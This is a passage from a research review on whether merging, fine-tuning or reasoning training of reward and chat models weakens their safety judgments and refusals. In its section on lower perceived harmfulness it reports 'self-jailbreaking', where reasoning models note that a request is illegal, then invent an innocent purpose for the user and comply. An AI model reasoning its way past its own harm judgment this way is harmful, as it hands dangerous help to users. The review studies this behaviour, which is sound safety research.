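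To test whether these neurons matter, they set the activations to zero (ablation) and measured accuracy again. The effects on XSTest are below, with the means again calculated from the published scores.

| Reward model | Should refuse | Should respond | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless-only | 98.7 → 71.2 | 5.8 → 32.8 | 52.2 → 52.0 |
| Helpful-only | 11.5 → 27.5 | 91.4 → 70.1 | 51.4 → 48.8 |
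| Mixed | 86.1 → 52.4 | 63.9 → 61.0 | 75.0 → 56.7 |

After ablation, the specialists' accuracy fell on one half and rose on the other. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that neurons for one objective actively suppress the other. But if ablation just made the scores noisier, every accuracy would drift towards 50%, so an accuracy of 99% would fall and one of 6% would rise. Accuracy moved towards 50% on nearly all the two-way tasks in the study. GPT-2 medium is an exception that noise cannot explain. After ablation, its harmless-only version preferred refusal on only 39% of XSTest's harmful prompts and compliance on 71% of the harmless ones, so it had switched from favouring refusal to favouring compliance.

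The helpful and harmless sets of neurons overlap by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random from the same layers. Tanwar and Atanasova define overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. By that definition, two sets that each contain 10% of all neurons and overlap by 50% would share 6.7% of all neurons, but they report that under 5% are shared. The figures fit better if 50% means that half of each set is shared.

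Next they silenced the shared and unshared neurons separately in the mixed models.

| Neurons silenced in the mixed model | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The shared neurons clearly matter most, but they may not be specific to the two objectives. The selection method picks neurons with high average activation, and some neurons are probably highly active on any text. Those would appear in both sets, and silencing them would impair the model generally. The comparison with random neurons from the same layers does not rule this out, but a comparison with the neurons most active on unrelated text could.

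Silencing the harmlessness-only neurons changed accuracy little on average, but it lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the "should refuse" parts of XSTest and RM-Bench and raised it by 6 and 10 points on the "should respond" parts. The gains moved accuracy further above 50%, so noise does not explain them. These neurons seem to contribute to a general preference for refusal.

In the final experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching. They ran a specialist and a mixed model on the same text and replaced the mixed model's activations in the shared neurons with the specialist's. They did this once with the helpful-only model as the specialist and once with the harmless-only model. They scored the result +1 if both replacements moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

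| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random, for comparison with shared | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| Unshared | +0.38 | +0.03 |
| Random, for comparison with unshared | 0.00 | +0.02 |

On the harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons usually pushed the mixed model in opposite directions, depending on which specialist supplied their activations. On the helpfulness tasks, there was hardly any pattern. For RewardBench 2 mathematics, the two specialists' activations always pushed the model in the same direction, but this also happened with random neurons, so the test provides no evidence of a conflict over mathematics.

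Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two objectives compete for the same neurons and that this causes the mixed models' losses. Their patching results support the competition claim better than the causal one. One specialist nearly always prefers refusal and the other nearly always prefers compliance, so activations that carry this preference should push in opposite directions. A mixed model could still use the same neurons without any loss if they activated strongly for harmful requests and weakly for harmless ones. To show that sharing causes the loss, researchers would have to separate the two functions and find that the mixed model improves.

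*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), an earlier study of language models that write answers, reached a similar conclusion by a similar method. It found that the neurons most important for safety overlapped strongly with those for helpfulness and much less with those for other learned preferences, so the overlap is less likely to consist only of neurons that are active on everything. Copying activations from helpfulness-trained models into safety-trained ones made the latter more helpful and less safe in all three models tested, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. The paper attributes the trade-off to the two objectives needing different activation patterns in the same neurons.

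### How much depends on the dataset

All 54 reward models were trained on HH-RLHF, whose harmlessness labels don't reliably identify good refusals. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the answers that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% were proper refusals or helpful explanations of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer, for example by repeating the question, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn to favour useless answers, which may be why the harmless-only models did so badly on ordinary instructions. The labels may also explain part of the apparent conflict between safety and helpfulness.

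Results from policies also suggest that the conflict varies between datasets. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then the other using direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs but no separate reward model. They measured how often training moved the policy towards the chosen answer, so 50% means no net change.

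| First objective trained | Effect on | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 38.1% | 51.4% |
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 41.1% | 73.5% |

Training on HH-RLHF for either helpfulness or harmlessness made the other worse. With PKU-SafeRLHF, a newer preference dataset, helpfulness training made the policy considerably more harmless. The conflict in HH-RLHF also looks avoidable in principle, because Bhandari and colleagues found no pairs with reversed labels and less than 1% overlap between the prompts of its two parts. In the settings they measured, the gradients of the second objective were nearly orthogonal to those of the first, so direct opposition between the gradients is unlikely to be the main cause of the conflict. They measured gradients only in the matrices LoRA adds.

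Training a reward model on helpfulness data probably conflicts with safety more than training it on mathematics data does. Helpfulness pairs teach the model to prefer responses that engage with the user's request, while safety pairs teach it to score those responses lower when the request is harmful. Mathematics pairs usually compare two attempts at the same problem, both of which comply with the request. They can teach the model to prefer correct or detailed work, but they don't directly teach it to prefer compliance to refusal.

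## Refusal and harm recognition in merged and fine-tuned language models

Researchers have studied the effects of merging and fine-tuning on safety much more in language models that write text than in reward models. This research is indirect evidence about reward models, because a model that writes answers can lose its refusals in ways that a reward model cannot. But it includes measurements that the merging experiments on reward models lack, such as task vector lengths and whether the model still recognises harm internally.

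### Linear averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE

Linear averaging is the weighted average described earlier. SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) moves from one model's weights to the other's along an arc instead of a straight line, which preserves the length of the weight vector. For two perpendicular vectors of length 1, the halfway point has length 0.71 on the line and 1 on the arc. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that the two models' weight vectors are almost parallel, so the two methods give nearly the same result.

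TIES drops the smallest entries of each task vector and, where two entries have opposite signs, keeps only the larger. Suppose one model raised a weight by 0.005 and the other lowered it by 0.001. Linear averaging with equal shares raises the weight by 0.002, while TIES raises it by 0.005. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) presents keeping only the larger change as an advantage when models have learned conflicting values, because the dominant signal survives. But TIES can also erase a skill that depends on small changes.

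DARE drops entries at random and scales up the rest. For example, if it drops 90% of them, it multiplies the others by ten. DARE-TIES then applies the TIES sign rule to the remaining entries.

### Merging a harm grader with a refusal model

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two models that had learned different safety tasks. Both started from Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-point scale, using about 9,000 examples. The other learned to refuse disguised harmful requests, using 262,000 examples. Each merge gave the two models equal weight.

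| Model | Grading accuracy | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests not refused | Mean of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 | 60.8 |
| Grading model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 50.4 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 | 80.9 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 80.9 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 | 78.3 |
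| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 79.1 |

The last column is calculated from the published scores. Merging mostly preserved refusal, at 81% to 85%, but reduced grading accuracy from 77.0% to 12.9% or less.

The grading scores are too low to show that merging destroyed the ability to recognise harm, as Choudhary and colleagues conclude. Picking one of the four grades at random would give 25%, so a score of 0.6% suggests the model hardly ever gave a grade. It may have refused or answered the medical prompt instead. The original Gemma model, which had no training in this grading task, scored 0.3%. Choudhary and colleagues don't report how often the merged models gave a valid grade, so these models may have stopped giving valid grades but still recognised harm.

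The last column of the table supports this reading. The merged models distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as the refusal model did, and much better than the original Gemma model. But they lost the finer skill of grading harm on a scale, which is arguably closer to what a reward model does when it scores answers.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss to the lengths of the task vectors. The refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer. The cosine between them was only 0.011, so they were nearly perpendicular rather than opposed. This looks like the dominance route described earlier. If the refusal vector is 4.5 times as long, the earlier formula implies that linear averaging keeps 52% of the grading model's learning along its original direction, but also moves the merged model perpendicular to that direction by 2.25 times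 the grading vector's length. TIES favours the longer vector even more, and the refusal vector determined the sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts.

### The run with matched data

The refusal model had about 29 times as much training data as the grading model, which could explain why its task vector was longer. Choudhary and colleagues therefore trained a second refusal model on only 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The table shows each score with the full data and then with the matched data. (With matched data, SLERP gave the same scores as linear averaging.)

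| Model | Grading accuracy | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal model | 0.8 → 0.4 | 88.0 → 77.0 | 73.8 → 69.1 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 → 10.5 | 81.1 → 58.8 | 81.0 → 81.9 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 → 0.4 | 82.2 → 69.2 | 74.3 → 79.1 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 → 20.0 | 85.3 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 92.4 |

Choudhary and colleagues read this run as causal support for their explanation, mainly because DARE-TIES now favoured grading over refusal. I think it supports the explanation only in part, because the DARE-TIES merge had lost nearly all of the refusal training without recovering much of the grading skill. It still graded worse than random guessing, and its refusal behaviour was almost the same as the original Gemma model's.

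Under this explanation, the linear merge should have graded better with the smaller dataset, which cut the number of large entries in the refusal vector about fortyfold, but it graded slightly worse. Dilution could explain this, since equal weighting halves the grading vector regardless of what the other model has learned. Averaging the grading model with the original Gemma model would test for dilution, but Choudhary and colleagues report no such merge.

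The paper acknowledges that the matched run also changed two things, because the new refusal model had smaller weight changes and was worse at refusing. It suggests separating these effects by rescaling the two full-data task vectors to equal length before merging. The study covers only one small model, one pair of tasks and one merging weight.

### Merging a mathematics skill into chat models

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran experiments closer to those in *DogeRM*. They merged a mathematics skill into three chat models, using four merging methods and five merging weights. They then gave each merged model 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed that it was.

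| Chat model | Harmful answers before merging | After merging in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17% | Lower at every merging weight, 7% at the lowest |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20% | Lower at every merging weight, 9% at the lowest |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 48% | Higher |

The improvement in Llama and Qwen is mostly an artefact of how requests for copyrighted text were scored, so these results suggest no real change in safety. For Mistral, merging in a mathematics model was about as harmful as merging in a model with its refusals removed (51% to 65% across both kinds of merge). Results from the four merging methods differed by no more than 3.5 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that merging in a harmless skill erodes safety only where the starting model's safety training was weak. This is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

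Qwen and Llama merges that looked equally safe on plain requests differed widely on requests designed to get around refusals. The weakness to such requests came mostly from the original chat model rather than from merging. RewardBench safety scores may miss similar weaknesses, since most of the benchmark's harmful prompts are plain requests.

### Safety mechanisms that remain but do not act

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that LLaMA-2 and Mistral gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on school mathematics or code. Several studies have examined whether such training erases what a model has learned about safety or only stops the model from acting on it.

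In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation. They studied language models further trained on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. One Llama-based model answered 29% of the harmful requests in a standard test set. Adding a few example refusals to the prompt cut this to 1% without changing the weights, but also lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 88% to 77%.

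Li and colleagues then looked for neurons that matter for reasoning but not for safety. They scored each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of its input, took the top 40% on reasoning problems, and excluded those in the top 30% on safety data. Removing the selected weights made the models clearly safer, while removing a random 20% of neurons did not. They infer that overactive reasoning mechanisms mask the safety mechanisms. But they report results on two benchmarks, and they chose the cut-offs by how safe the pruned model became on one and built the safety data from the other, so the measured effect is probably too large.

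In a final step, they trained small add-on matrices to make the full model's activations on harmful prompts resemble the pruned model's. The rate of harmful answers fell to 0% or 1% in four reasoning models, while their mathematics accuracy fell by at most two points. The rate also fell from 66% to 6% in a medical model and from 47% to 3% in a finance model. A single model can therefore reason well and refuse reliably. This result is weaker evidence for masking, because the extra training may have created a new refusal mechanism instead of uncovering an old one.

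*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in many reasoning models with weak safety, a simple classifier trained on internal activations detected a strong intention to refuse throughout the written reasoning. This signal dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

### Lower perceived harmfulness

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that some models use their own reasoning to justify answering harmful requests. They tested nine models given extra training in mathematics, code or science reasoning. On 313 harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before this training and 60% to 95% of the time after it. An answer counted as harmful if it contained even one non-trivial detail. In many cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that the request was illegal, then assumed that the user was a security professional or a novelist, and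 helped.

Yong and Bach found one direction in the model's activations that tracks compliance and another that tracks the request's perceived harmfulness. In 102 examples, sentences containing such excuses raised compliance by 3.1 units on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When the model rewrote these sentences without the excuses, the new versions had little effect on either measure. Pushing the activations back towards "harmful" after an excuse led to more refusals.

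When asked directly, three of the reasoning models still labelled 95% to 99% of the harmful requests unsafe. But this test contained no harmless requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would score 100%.

Training on general instructions seems to leave perceived harmfulness almost unchanged. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama3-8B's activations at the last token of harmful prompts before and after such training. Compliance rose considerably, but the measure of perceived harmfulness changed only slightly. Harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separate in plots of the activations. These findings are compatible with Yong and Bach's, because Zhang and colleagues measured the model before it wrote anything, whereas Yong and Bach measured the effect of sentences it had already written.

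Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, isolated the effect of written reasoning by using Qwen3 models, which let users switch it on or off. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points across all four model sizes, although the increase in the largest model was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054). The weights were identical in both modes, so interference between skills during training can't explain the difference.

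### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Not all reasoning training seems to damage safety. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Across several Qwen2.5 models and five sets of harmful prompts, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3 points on average, while supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions raised it by 25.

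They also offer a theory. The model picks a reasoning path and then writes it out, and training includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, training multiplies the probability of each path by w = exp(g/β), where g is the path's chance of earning the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If s is the chance that a path gives a safe answer, then

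change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w],

with the covariance and the mean computed over the starting model's paths. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time. If neither refusing nor complying can earn a reward, w is the same for both and the refusal rate stays at 90%. If complying always earned the reward and refusing never did, the refusal rate would fall to 77% at β = 1 and to almost zero at β = 0.0001, the value Cho and colleagues used for their 7B models. The penalty therefore offers little protection by itself, and the result depends on the independence assumption.

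The theory also leaves out interference. The proof finds the best set of paths for each prompt separately, which assumes that training on mathematics can leave the answers to harmful requests unchanged. In a real network, both kinds of prompt use the same weights, so training on one can change the answers to the other.

The average in the experiments hides differences between models. The table shows the rate of harmful answers on the largest test set, which has 1,000 prompts.

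| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 |
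| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.9 | 50.3 |

Only the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B became safer, and that model was already very unsafe. The rise in the 32B model is almost four standard errors, though its scores on the four smaller test sets hardly changed. So reinforcement learning harmed safety much less than supervised training did, but it did not always preserve it.

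The comparison is also uneven, because the supervised models learned far more. On AIME24, a set of hard competition mathematics problems, the 32B model scored 13.3% before training and 16.7% after reinforcement learning, compared with 53.3% and 60.0% after supervised training. Training that barely changes a model is unlikely to remove its refusals. However, one of Yong and Bach's nine models was trained with reinforcement learning alone, on about 47,000 mathematics problems, and was still much less safe than its starting model.

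Latif and colleagues also report results for a version of OLMo 3 trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics directly from the base model. Unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 35.1% on one benchmark and rose from 35.4% to 39.2% on another. Overall, this is close to no change, but a base model makes few refusals that training could remove.

### Which findings apply to reward models

Guard models, which label requests or answers as safe or unsafe, are the models in this literature most similar to reward models. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 ordinary instruction examples. Refusal rates fell from 85% to 0% in Granite Guardian and from 35% to 5% in WildGuard, but rose from 5% to 15% in LlamaGuard.

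These numbers are poor evidence of how well a model judges harm. Hossain and colleagues used only 20 harmful prompts and searched the outputs for refusal phrases, but guard models are meant to output labels. Even before fine-tuning, 90% of LlamaGuard's outputs counted as "ambiguous" by this measure. In the fine-tuned Granite Guardian, the measured distance between harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero, which suggests that the whole model broke down, not just its safety judgments.

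Findings about the weights should apply most directly to reward models. Averaging shrinks a reward model's task vector by the same factor as any other model's, and a long specialist vector moves the merged model just as far. Developers can measure the lengths of both task vectors and the cosine between them before merging. Anyone could use the public models from Lin and colleagues' LLaMA-2 merges to check whether the mathematics specialists' vectors are much longer.

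The scalar head makes other findings harder to apply to reward models. It always returns a number, so a merged reward model can't stop giving grades, as the merged Gemma models seem to have done. But the head's weights stay fixed while the activations it receives change. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested a similar situation by training a linear classifier on a safe model's activations and applying it, unchanged, after fine-tuning had damaged the model's refusals. The classifier still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones in 75% to 99.5% of comparisons across 72 settings. Yet in 49 of those settings, its original cut-off between the two classes was at most 60% accurate (chance is 50%).

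A reward model has no such cut-off for single prompts, because its ranking loss and benchmarks depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. A general rise in compliance, like the one Zhang and colleagues found, would therefore matter only if it raised the scores of compliant answers more than those of refusals. Nobody has measured whether this happens in a merged reward model.

Refusing and judging may also rely on different information inside a model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found no detectable overlap in OLMo between the direction that controls refusals and the one that controls moral judgments. Training that damages refusals could therefore leave moral judgments intact, so the loss of refusals in chat models may overstate the risk to reward models' safety judgments.

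Yong and Bach found models that invent an innocent purpose for a harmful request. Reward models that write critiques could do the same, but those with a scalar head can't, because they write no reasoning. Su and colleagues' critique-writing model became less accurate on safety after training in mathematics and code. It started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models in which Yong and Bach found this behaviour.

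## What released reward models show

Early released reward models show no tendency for stronger reasoning to go with weaker safety judgments, which is what we would expect if added reasoning skill made those judgments worse. On RewardBench, UltraRM-13B scored 82.0 for reasoning and 45.8 for safety, but Starling-RM-34B scored about 90 on both. PairRM, with only 400 million parameters, did badly on both (60.0 and 31.5). High scores on both have since become common. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists eleven models, six of which score above 90 on both.

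### Correlations between reasoning and safety

Published score tables allow a more systematic check. Most cover released models, which differ in many ways. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) instead gave 40 chat models the same reward training, once with the Bradley–Terry loss and once with a regression that predicts ratings of qualities such as correctness and coherence. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected RM-Bench results for 15 reward models with a scalar head.

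The correlations below are calculated from the published scores. A positive value means that models with better reasoning scores also tend to have better safety scores.

| Source | Models | Score compared with safety | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues, top 20 | 20 | RewardBench reasoning | +0.27 |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* | 11 | RewardBench reasoning | +0.67 |
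| Malik and colleagues, top 21 | 21 | RewardBench 2 mathematics | −0.22 |
| The same, without prompted judges | 15 | RewardBench 2 mathematics | +0.41 |
| Chen and colleagues, scalar models | 15 | RM-Bench mathematics | +0.34 |
| The same, without SteerLM-70B | 14 | RM-Bench mathematics | −0.06 |
| Ahrabian and colleagues, regression | 40 | RewardBench reasoning | +0.73 |
| Ahrabian and colleagues, Bradley–Terry | 40 | RewardBench reasoning | +0.39 |

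Only the correlations for the eleven-model list and the two 40-model rows are statistically significant at the 5% level. With 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant.

The clearest negative correlation between mathematics and safety scores comes from mixing two kinds of model. Six of the 21 leading models on RewardBench 2 are prompted judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. They average 78 in mathematics and 90 in safety, while the other fifteen average 69 and 93. Among those fifteen, the correlation is positive, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the best mathematics score (77.6) and the second-best safety score (96.7). Malik and colleagues note that providers' safety filters may have blocked some safety prompts, which could have changed commercial judges' scores.

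Leaderboards tend to understate a positive relation between reasoning and safety. Models reach the top 20 on their average score, so those weak at both are missing, while a model weak at only one can still qualify. The 40 models that Ahrabian and colleagues trained were not selected this way, which may be one reason for their higher correlation.

### What else differs between released models

Released models differ in base model, training data and size as well as reasoning skill, so even a reliable correlation would not show that reasoning skill helps or harms safety judgments. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and the largest reward model that Malik and colleagues released both descend from Llama 3.1 70B, and both score 69.9 in RewardBench 2 mathematics. In safety, INF-ORM scores 96.4 and the other model scores 88.4. That eight-point difference comes from something other than mathematical skill, most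 likely the preference data.

Larger models are usually better at both safety and reasoning, but size does not explain the whole correlation between the two in the 40-model study. Among the 21 models with at least 6 billion parameters, the regression scores for safety and reasoning still have a correlation of 0.62.

Contamination can also create a positive correlation between reasoning and safety scores. If a developer's training data overlap with a benchmark's prompts, both scores can rise without any gain in ability. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less well for other developers' models than for their own, and they suspect some developers tuned their models to the older benchmark.

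The scores for DeepSeek-PairRM-27B in the RewardBench table that Chen and colleagues compiled are inconsistent. The four category scores average 81.7, but the printed overall score is 87.1. The model's scores of 92.0 for reasoning and 52.3 for safety look like severe interference, but if the other three category scores and the overall score are right, the safety score should be about 74.

### The same reward training on different base models

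The study of 40 models by Ahrabian and colleagues shows how much a reward model's safety score depends on training that came before the preference data. None of the models specialises in mathematics or code, so the study cannot show whether building on such a model gives a worse safety judge. The scores below are from the regression method.

| Starting model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction tuning | 64.7 | 79.1 |
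| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 83.5 | 78.5 |

Every row used the same reward data, so about 20 points of safety accuracy came from the earlier instruction tuning. If a mathematics specialist has lost the effects of that tuning, a reward model built on it may start with poorer safety judgments, and preference data with few safety pairs may not repair them. This prediction is an inference from chat models.

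The last stage of Tulu 3 is the closest in the study to added mathematical training. It raised the reward model's safety score by 1.2 points and lowered its reasoning score by 1.6. Malik and colleagues built reward models from the same two stages with three data mixtures, and the change in safety ranged from −1.1 to +0.5 points. Mathematics did not improve with any of the three mixtures, so these results cannot show a trade-off between mathematics and safety.

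A comparison between Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct looks more like one. Qwen is a general chat model that is strong at mathematics. Malik and colleagues trained both on the same mixtures and report the best run for each, with these RewardBench 2 scores:

| Training data | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, safety | Llama, mathematics | Llama, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 64.5 | 78.4 | 63.9 | 86.7 |
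| Skywork | 71.6 | 83.6 | 66.7 | 92.0 |
| Both | 71.6 | 79.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |

In every comparison of the instruction-tuned models, Qwen is ahead in mathematics and behind in safety. Without instruction tuning, Qwen's base model still scored higher than Llama's in mathematics after training on both mixtures (68.3 and 61.2), but their safety scores were almost equal (83.1 and 82.7). Starting from the instruction-tuned versions raised Llama's safety score by 6.9 points and lowered Qwen's by 3.3. The two companies' instruction tuning therefore seems to affect safety more than the difference in mathematics does.

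The length of training also matters. The Qwen result for the Tulu mixture comes from two passes over the data. After one pass, the reward model scored 70.5 in mathematics and 88.0 in safety, better on both than the Llama model, which was also trained for one pass. (The table of these runs labels several columns wrongly, but its two-pass row matches the published domain scores.) The second pass lowered Qwen's scores by 6.0 points in mathematics and 9.6 in safety. It still raised the average by 0.3, because scores for staying on topic and for questions with many right answers went up. Much of the apparent trade-off in the Tulu row therefore comes from choosing the run with the best average.

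### Reward models that reason in text

Some reward models write out their reasoning before they judge. Chen and colleagues trained one such family, RM-R1. Given a prompt and two answers, an RM-R1 model first classifies the task as "reasoning" or "chat". For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and checks the answers against its solution. For a chat task, a category that includes safety questions, it writes a list of weighted criteria and applies them. During reinforcement learning, its reward is 1 if it names the better answer and −1 otherwise.

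This training raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's RewardBench reasoning score from 86.3 to 95.2 and its safety score from 86.8 to 91.9. The training data included examples of both skills, since it drew on the Skywork mixture, which contains safety pairs. The instruction to treat reasoning and chat differently may also help keep reasoning and safety judgments separate. Adding that instruction to an earlier version raised the reasoning score by 2.1 points and the safety score by 0.8.

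Chen and colleagues also started from "distilled" models, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate the long worked solutions of its R1 model. The table compares these with ordinary Qwen chat models of the same size. RMB is another benchmark of answer pairs.

| Starting model | RM-Bench mathematics | RM-Bench safety | RewardBench safety | RMB harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Instruct, 7B | 67.0 | 92.6 | 85.2 | 76.5 |
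| DeepSeek-distilled, 7B | 83.9 | 85.3 | 78.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen Instruct, 14B | 75.4 | 93.6 | 86.9 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek-distilled, 14B | 90.5 | 94.1 | 89.3 | 76.9 |
| Qwen Instruct, 32B | 80.2 | 93.9 | 91.9 | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-distilled, 32B | 91.8 | 95.4 | 91.1 | 77.1 |

At 7B, the distilled version scores 17 points higher on mathematics and 7 to 10 points lower on safety. DeepSeek built it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mathematics specialist that Cho and colleagues found to be very unsafe. The 14B and 32B versions are built on general Qwen models, so the 7B pair is the best evidence here that a specialised base can lead to a worse safety judge.

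The distilled 7B version also scored lower outside safety, by 5 points on RewardBench chat, 8 on hard chat and 8 on RMB helpfulness. Its training also differed, since only the Qwen Instruct versions were first trained on 8,700 judgments written by stronger models.

At 14B and 32B, the large mathematics gains remain, but the safety gap mostly disappears, except on RMB harmlessness, where the distilled 32B model trails by 3.8 points. That model scores 95.4 on RM-Bench safety, close to the 95.7 of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best scalar model in the comparison, and it beats the Skywork model by 31 points in mathematics. A large gain in mathematical judgment therefore does not have to reduce safety accuracy.

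Comparisons between RM-R1 and scalar models built on the same base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, show no consistent winner. On RewardBench, RM-R1 scored 85.2 for safety and 86.7 for reasoning. Ahrabian and colleagues' regression model scored 87.8 and 90.7, while their Bradley–Terry model scored 78.1 and 74.1. Neither scalar model was trained on the same data as RM-R1.

On RewardBench 2, text-reasoning models do much worse on safety. Yue and colleagues tested several of them. For comparison, the last row shows the scalar model that Malik and colleagues trained on Skywork data.

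| Model | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reward training | 59.0 | 69.6 |
| RM-R1, Qwen Instruct 7B | 44.6 | 44.4 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled 7B | 61.5 | 31.5 |
| RRM-7B | 56.6 | 43.4 |
| RRM-32B | 76.7 | 55.1 |
| Scalar model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 71.6 | 83.6 |

RM-R1 was trained to compare two answers rather than four, so the four-answer format may account for some of its losses, including the low mathematics score of the Qwen Instruct version. The format is less likely to explain the poor safety score of RRM-32B, another text-reasoning model, which does well in mathematics.

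Another possible reason is how the benchmark defines a correct refusal. In one item, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct choice is the answer that declines. A judge that writes its own criteria could reasonably prefer an answer that helps. Yue and colleagues showed how much a judge's instructions matter. They generated a written guide for each domain from 100 examples. Adding the guide to the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's safety score from 69.6 to 93.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 68.0 to 96.4, without changing the models' weights.

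These models could evidently pick the refusals once they had suitable instructions, so a low RewardBench 2 safety score need not mean that a model has lost knowledge of what is harmful. The result does not show that the models are good at distinguishing harmful from harmless, because a guide that simply favours refusals would be enough on this test.

Later text-reasoning models continue to improve overall. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that BR-RM-Qwen-14B, which judges in two rounds, scored 85.9 on RM-Bench, compared with 70.9 for the scalar INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. Like the earlier averages, these overall scores are weak evidence about safety.

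### From a safety score to a policy's behaviour

A benchmark score can predict a policy's safety only if the reward model judges new prompts equally well. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that the safety judgments of nearly all the reward models it tested were fragile when the inputs changed, and RewardBench 2 exposed more of these failures than RM-Bench.

The gap is wider for agents, which use tools over many steps. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), open scalar reward models scored 49% to 57% on pairs that test safety refusals by agents, about the same as guessing. These models included INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which scored 96.4 for safety on RewardBench 2. Prompted judges ranged from 41% to 85%. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) also found that models better at judging an agent's perception and planning were not always better at judging its safety.

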